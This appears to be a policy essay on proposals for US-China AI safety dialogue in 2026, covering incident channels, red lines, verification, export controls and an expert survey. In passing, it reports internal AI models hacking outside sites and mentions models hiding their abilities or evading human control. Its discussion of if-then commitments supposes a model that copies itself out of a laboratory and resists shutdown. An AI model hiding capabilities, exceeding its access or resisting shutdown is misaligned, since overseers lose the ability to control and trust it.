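Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would share ways of testing whether a model can design a pathogen or evade human control. American officials could also learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its censorship. Each side would also find out what precautions the other takes, because Sheehan argues that without this information, leaders will assume their rival takes none.

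He wants the two sides to gain confidence in each other's understanding of the technology and its risks, though he doesn't expect them to trust each other's promises. For example, American officials might ask how a Chinese laboratory checks whether a model is hiding its abilities. A Chinese official who can describe the tests, the failures and the repairs, rather than only repeating that China takes the problem seriously, has probably dealt with it. Detailed knowledge is harder to fake than good intentions, so this partly avoids the problem that either side can give assurances it doesn't mean. But a government may understand a danger well and still accept it to stay ahead.

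Before the May summit, MacCarthy and Schonander argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the talks should seek a common understanding without negotiating specific outcomes. Their July article describes regular meetings of specialists from government agencies, starting with a short list of risks: AI-assisted hacking, help with building weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable models in critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls, China's free release of models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. In their view, the talks shouldn't aim even for shared norms, though red lines might follow once some trust exists. They allow for one possible promise, to contact the other side between meetings when something urgent happens.

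The R Street Institute tells the governments not to sign anything, but it supports voluntary norms, crisis channels and work towards a consensus on military AI. It objects to enforceable limits, and it worries that officials who need something to announce after a summit will end up agreeing to them. It also thinks the Treasury, which leads the American delegation, should not set technical norms for AI safety.

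### Talks that aim at commitments

Technology policy consultant Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control either. He thinks the dialogue could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines around AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, theft of models, and use by third parties, as quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), which draws on Triolo's work, expects the process to take at least one to two years. The process might combine technical channels, political oversight and confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and biosecurity.

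The term "red line" could cause misunderstandings in such a negotiation because people use it differently. Triolo seems to mean conduct that the governments would treat as unacceptable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses it for a level of dangerous capability or behaviour in a model that calls for more concern. In one CISS text, red lines mark sensitive subjects on which the two countries can't cooperate. If an American proposed "red lines for biosecurity", meaning a ban, a Chinese listener might hear a request to leave the subject alone.

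Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, eventually wants limits on AI in both countries, but in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he calls an effective agreement "unattainable" for now. He expects China to refuse meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up, and to break any it accepts. He recommends a narrow dialogue alongside much tighter export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. A frightened Chinese government might then accept an agreement that also placed modest limits on American AI. His advice for the present is therefore close to R Street's, although he hopes for a different result. MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, present him as someone who would use the dialogue to negotiate limits.

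The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, proposed five deliverables in September 2026. The table compares them with what the two governments had announced by early December.

| Proposed deliverable | Result |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An agreement to create an incident channel |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would call for slower development | None |
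| A working group on pacing frontier development, with a date to meet | A date for the next general dialogue, but no group on pacing |
| A declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | None |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | None, though Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control |

The governments thus accepted the item that doesn't limit anyone's technology and agreed to keep talking. The Center's other proposals weren't very demanding either. It didn't expect a treaty, and it wanted American officials to begin by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face break-in.

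### Whether information is enough in a race

Sheehan's approach works best for precautions that a country would take even if its rival took none. Suppose a week of extra testing does a country 1 point of harm by shrinking its lead but prevents accidents that would do 3 points of harm. The country will run the tests regardless of what its rival does. If its officials learn a better test from the other side, both countries become safer without either promising anything.

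Three months of testing might be different. Suppose a country that tests loses 12 points of lead if its rival doesn't test, but prevents accidents that would do 8 points of damage to itself and 6 to its rival. A country that tests alone ends up 4 points worse off. If both test, neither loses any lead and each avoids 14 points of damage. But if only its rival tests, a country gains 12 points of lead and avoids 6 points of damage, a total gain of 18. Each is therefore better off skipping the test whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries could still end up racing even if their officials explained every risk honestly.

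The behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 fits the idea that developers will take short precautions alone and longer ones only together. Both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. Both spoke in favour of a coordinated slowdown, but neither began a formal pause of its own. This isn't direct evidence about governments, and each company was competing with other American companies, which a promise from Beijing wouldn't restrain.

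Sheehan could reply that binding agreements aren't available, so the choice is between better information and none. He admits that parallel action may not be enough. Parallel action could still prevent the worst version of the race, in which each country skips even the week of testing because it wrongly believes the other has skipped it. That would be a considerable achievement, but it wouldn't give either country a reason to wait three months.

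### Whether either side could check a limit

McGuire thinks an agreement limiting AI would be impossible to verify, which is a serious objection to a slowdown but not to everything on the Center's list. Either government can test an emergency line by sending a message. Each can also see whether the other side's researchers are publishing their work on controlling AI, though not whether they have held back the best of it. The Center argues that even if only Americans published, Chinese developers might use the research to build safer models, which would also benefit Americans.

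A slowdown would require access that neither government now demands even from its own companies. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed evaluators with that role, along with checkpoints when a model shows dangerous abilities. American regulations don't require such evaluators either.

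The two governments could begin by testing whether a limit on computing power would be practical to monitor, before they negotiate one. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged Trump to seek an "AI deal" and suggested that each side could check the other's commitments by tracking its use of computing power. They cited the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. For AI, engineers from both sides could install a monitoring device in one data centre, run several training jobs of known size, and see whether the device measured them correctly.

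McGuire relies on a larger American lead instead. He expects China would then comply for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. But in the earlier model of a pledge, restraint holds only if both sides expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. A larger lead might help the United States catch China cheating, but it would make it harder for China to catch or punish the United States. China might sign out of weakness, but it would have little reason to believe that the United States would comply.

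### Early demands and empty ceremonies

Those who oppose seeking agreements in the talks fear that asking for them will make China stop listening. McGuire notes that Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have linked the Soviet Union's decline to its concessions. According to a column in Townhall, when an American visitor mentioned Soviet-American nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing, a Chinese participant replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Kimmel warns that China may see a proposal called Plan A as containment. The plan includes declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029.

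American requests since 2023 haven't had this effect, though. Washington sought a pledge on nuclear weapons before the Woodside summit, and Beijing resisted but agreed a year later. At Geneva the Americans asked for no agreement, and the talks lapsed anyway. In September 2026 they proposed an incident channel, and China accepted within a week. These requests were small. A formal demand for a slowdown might go worse, but neither government has made one.

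Talks can also continue without achieving much. The Los Angeles Times reported in *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026) that Trump ignored calls from industry and both parties to negotiate a framework for AI at the Washington summit. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the paper that the relationship had "stabilized at the top without stabilizing underneath". In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) accused Washington, Beijing and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action". The criticism is fair because both presidents could have done more, but the dialogue had barely begun.

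Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University agreed that the summit yielded little but was less disappointed. In War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, Bresnick wrote that neither government wanted to slow development, so the best available outcome was for each to understand the other's position better. Bresnick doubted that the incident channel, the one concrete product of September, would be much use, because China has difficulty sharing information in a crisis. On that view, the channel may matter less than the talks themselves.

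But people outside the room can't easily tell whether such a conversation is working. Kimmel points out that either government may want talks as a way to avoid acting. Talks can add an item to a thin summit document, make a country look responsible or delay binding rules. Sheehan's main test is whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, and outsiders have no public evidence of that. A small product, such as a published comparison of testing methods, would help them judge. Larger announcements can still be empty. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

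The Asia Society briefing gives a more practical reason for talks to fade. In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models often lack authority, and the agencies with authority can't test them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more testing expertise than any other American agency, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its model evaluations. CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes, several of which test models, though the network itself does not.

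The briefing says the Geneva channel ended mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. That is probably too strong, since a new president with little interest in the channel could have dropped it even if it had been well staffed. But staffing matters for both aims. Officials who have never tested a model can't learn much from an exchange of tests, and a ministry can't keep a promise about AI companies if it has no power over them.

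### Safety methods that make models stronger

Technical exchange can also give a rival useful technology. RAND gives several examples. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave acceptably, and the same method can train them to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of a model's hacking ability can also help a developer improve that ability. Research on how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese companies short of advanced chips.

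Sheehan accepts the problem and proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even adversaries to have it. But nobody can measure these percentages reliably in advance, and safety can change how people use a system. If a technique cuts the chance of failure by 25 per cent each time an army uses its AI, and the army then uses it twice as often, the expected number of failures rises by half.

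American officials had a similar worry about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to RAND, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. It withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

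The case for sharing techniques with China is that its researchers will probably discover most of them anyway. RAND replies that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress accelerates. Singer would share general methods but withhold sensitive details. American officials could explain how to organise a "red team", which tries to make a model misbehave, but would not disclose the prompts that make the model reveal dangerous information or the specialist biology used in the tests.

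RAND considers it safer to discuss risk management, incident reporting and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting, so Americans might also learn from the discussion. Some people favour technical exchange because it seems modest, and this advice is awkward for them. Experts who compare tests may reveal more than governments that promise to report accidents, even if the experts promise nothing. A duty to report is a stronger commitment, but an incident report can leave out how the model works.

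### Kimmel's survey of negotiators and safety experts

Kimmel asked 13 people which subjects an official dialogue could handle. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks about it. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks could lead to meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The topics came partly from the list Siddiqui and colleagues drew up in 2025.

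Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it was possible. Among the former officials, only two topics scored above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the problems more urgent.

Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

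- AI that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three mostly concern third parties that both governments fear. The two governments could cooperate on these without limiting their own armed forces, which may explain the high scores. The plan for the November talks was similar. Sources told Reuters, according to VOA, that some sessions would focus on managing misuse of AI.

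A sample of thirteen people can't establish much. With seven raters, one person changing a score from 4 to 2 lowers the average by almost 0.3 points, which could move a topic from just above the middle of the scale to just below it. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so the participants may share views that other experts don't. The officials were all American, so their ratings can't show what Chinese negotiators would accept.

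The difference between the groups is more credible than the ranking of individual topics because it appeared on nearly every topic, but it could have several causes. Former officials have seen talks collapse over Taiwan or a spy balloon, and may be right to expect that again. They may also be generalising from subjects on which the two countries had less in common. Track II participants meet Chinese experts who can speak more freely than officials, and people who think cooperation is hopeless probably don't join such talks.

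The survey also doesn't settle what the dialogue should aim for. "Meaningful progress" on biosecurity could mean a better understanding of each other's tests or a promise to withhold certain models. A respondent who gave biosecurity a 4 could have had either in mind.

### Trading chips for safety

Writers with quite different aims reject the most obvious bargain, in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer thinks Washington should refuse "chips for safety" as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any such exchange, and also oppose using safety talks to hold back Chinese models. McGuire says that helping China catch up would gamble American security on China's goodwill. A September column in the Jewish World Review argues that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips."

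Sheehan doubts that anyone will work properly on making advanced AI safe as a "half-hearted concession" to a foreign government, because the problem is difficult and keeps changing. He would walk away from the talks if Chinese officials wanted only chips. His argument is convincing for research and testing, where a reluctant laboratory can make only a show of effort. It is less convincing for conduct that the other side can observe, because Washington still gets the information if China declares a data centre or answers an urgent question only to get chips.

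A trade would also be hard to reverse. China could stop testing its models the day after the last shipment and keep the chips. The United States could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in stages, or by renting out computing power it could cut off. But in November it tightened controls on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Washington may have little it is willing to offer. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If so, permission to buy more H200s would probably not persuade Beijing to accept a burdensome limit. China would want better chips, which American officials are least willing to sell.

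McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks, but his plan also connects chips to safety, because the United States would tighten the controls until China had reason to accept limits. Sheehan's objection to half-hearted concessions applies here too, since a government under pressure may do as little as it can. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) adds that safety talks look like "delay tactics" to a country that believes it is falling behind. More pressure could therefore make Beijing more suspicious of the dialogue.

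McGuire might answer that Beijing is already suspicious, and that its fear of American AI would eventually outweigh its suspicion. The Soviet Union, for example, agreed to discuss missile defences only after the United States had decided to build its own. But the plan works only if Washington can widen the gap. McGuire expects Chinese production of AI computing power in 2026 to be about 2 per cent of what American firms have, and thinks Washington could close the loopholes that let China get more. Brundage and Werner think controls slow China but can't stop it from building very powerful systems, partly because researchers at companies such as DeepSeek have responded to the shortage by learning to do more with fewer chips.

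Experts also disagree about the size of the gap. McGuire puts it at eight months, while the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy cites a 2026 Stanford report that found the performance gap had effectively closed. If the Stanford report is right, an 18-month lead, and with it the agreement McGuire has in mind, is much further away than he assumes.

### One aim as a stage towards the other

Several authors would have governments share information first and make commitments later. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines after a gradual build-up of confidence. Kimmel suggests a working group that starts with easy information sharing and moves on to closer technical and political cooperation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation.

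The history of permissive action links offers some support. RAND argues that earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on the technology, and that the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. The Lima statement also came six months after the Geneva meeting, but that doesn't show that the meeting led to the statement.

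McGuire thinks a dialogue could build relationships but wouldn't change how Beijing sees its interests. He notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis. He doesn't want to wait for a similar AI disaster. But if one happened, officials who already knew each other and had a draft to work from could probably agree faster, so an agreement may require both fear and earlier contact.

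Gradual talks may also be too slow for the technology. McGuire says that AI models' abilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, they would increase 64-fold in the two years the Asia Society briefing allows for. By the time officials agreed on how to test today's models, those models might no longer be in use.

One way round this is to agree now on what would trigger a limit later. RAND calls such promises "if-then commitments", and the Center for American Progress's definition of a "genuine security threat" could work the same way. The governments might agree that if a model copies itself out of a laboratory and resists attempts to shut it down, its developer must stop training it and both governments must be told how it escaped. Nobody would have to slow down until that happened. While negotiating the trigger, officials would learn which events the other side fears most, so the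 negotiation would serve both aims. But a developer whose model met the condition would have a strong reason to hide the fact, and a government that wanted to stay ahead might help the developer hide it.

Announcing the stages in advance could also put off people who support only the first one. R Street already worries that talks will drift into negotiating limits, and Chinese officials suspect a trap. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Supporters of limits may therefore get further if each step is worth taking on its own. An incident channel is, but a working group on slowing development probably isn't.
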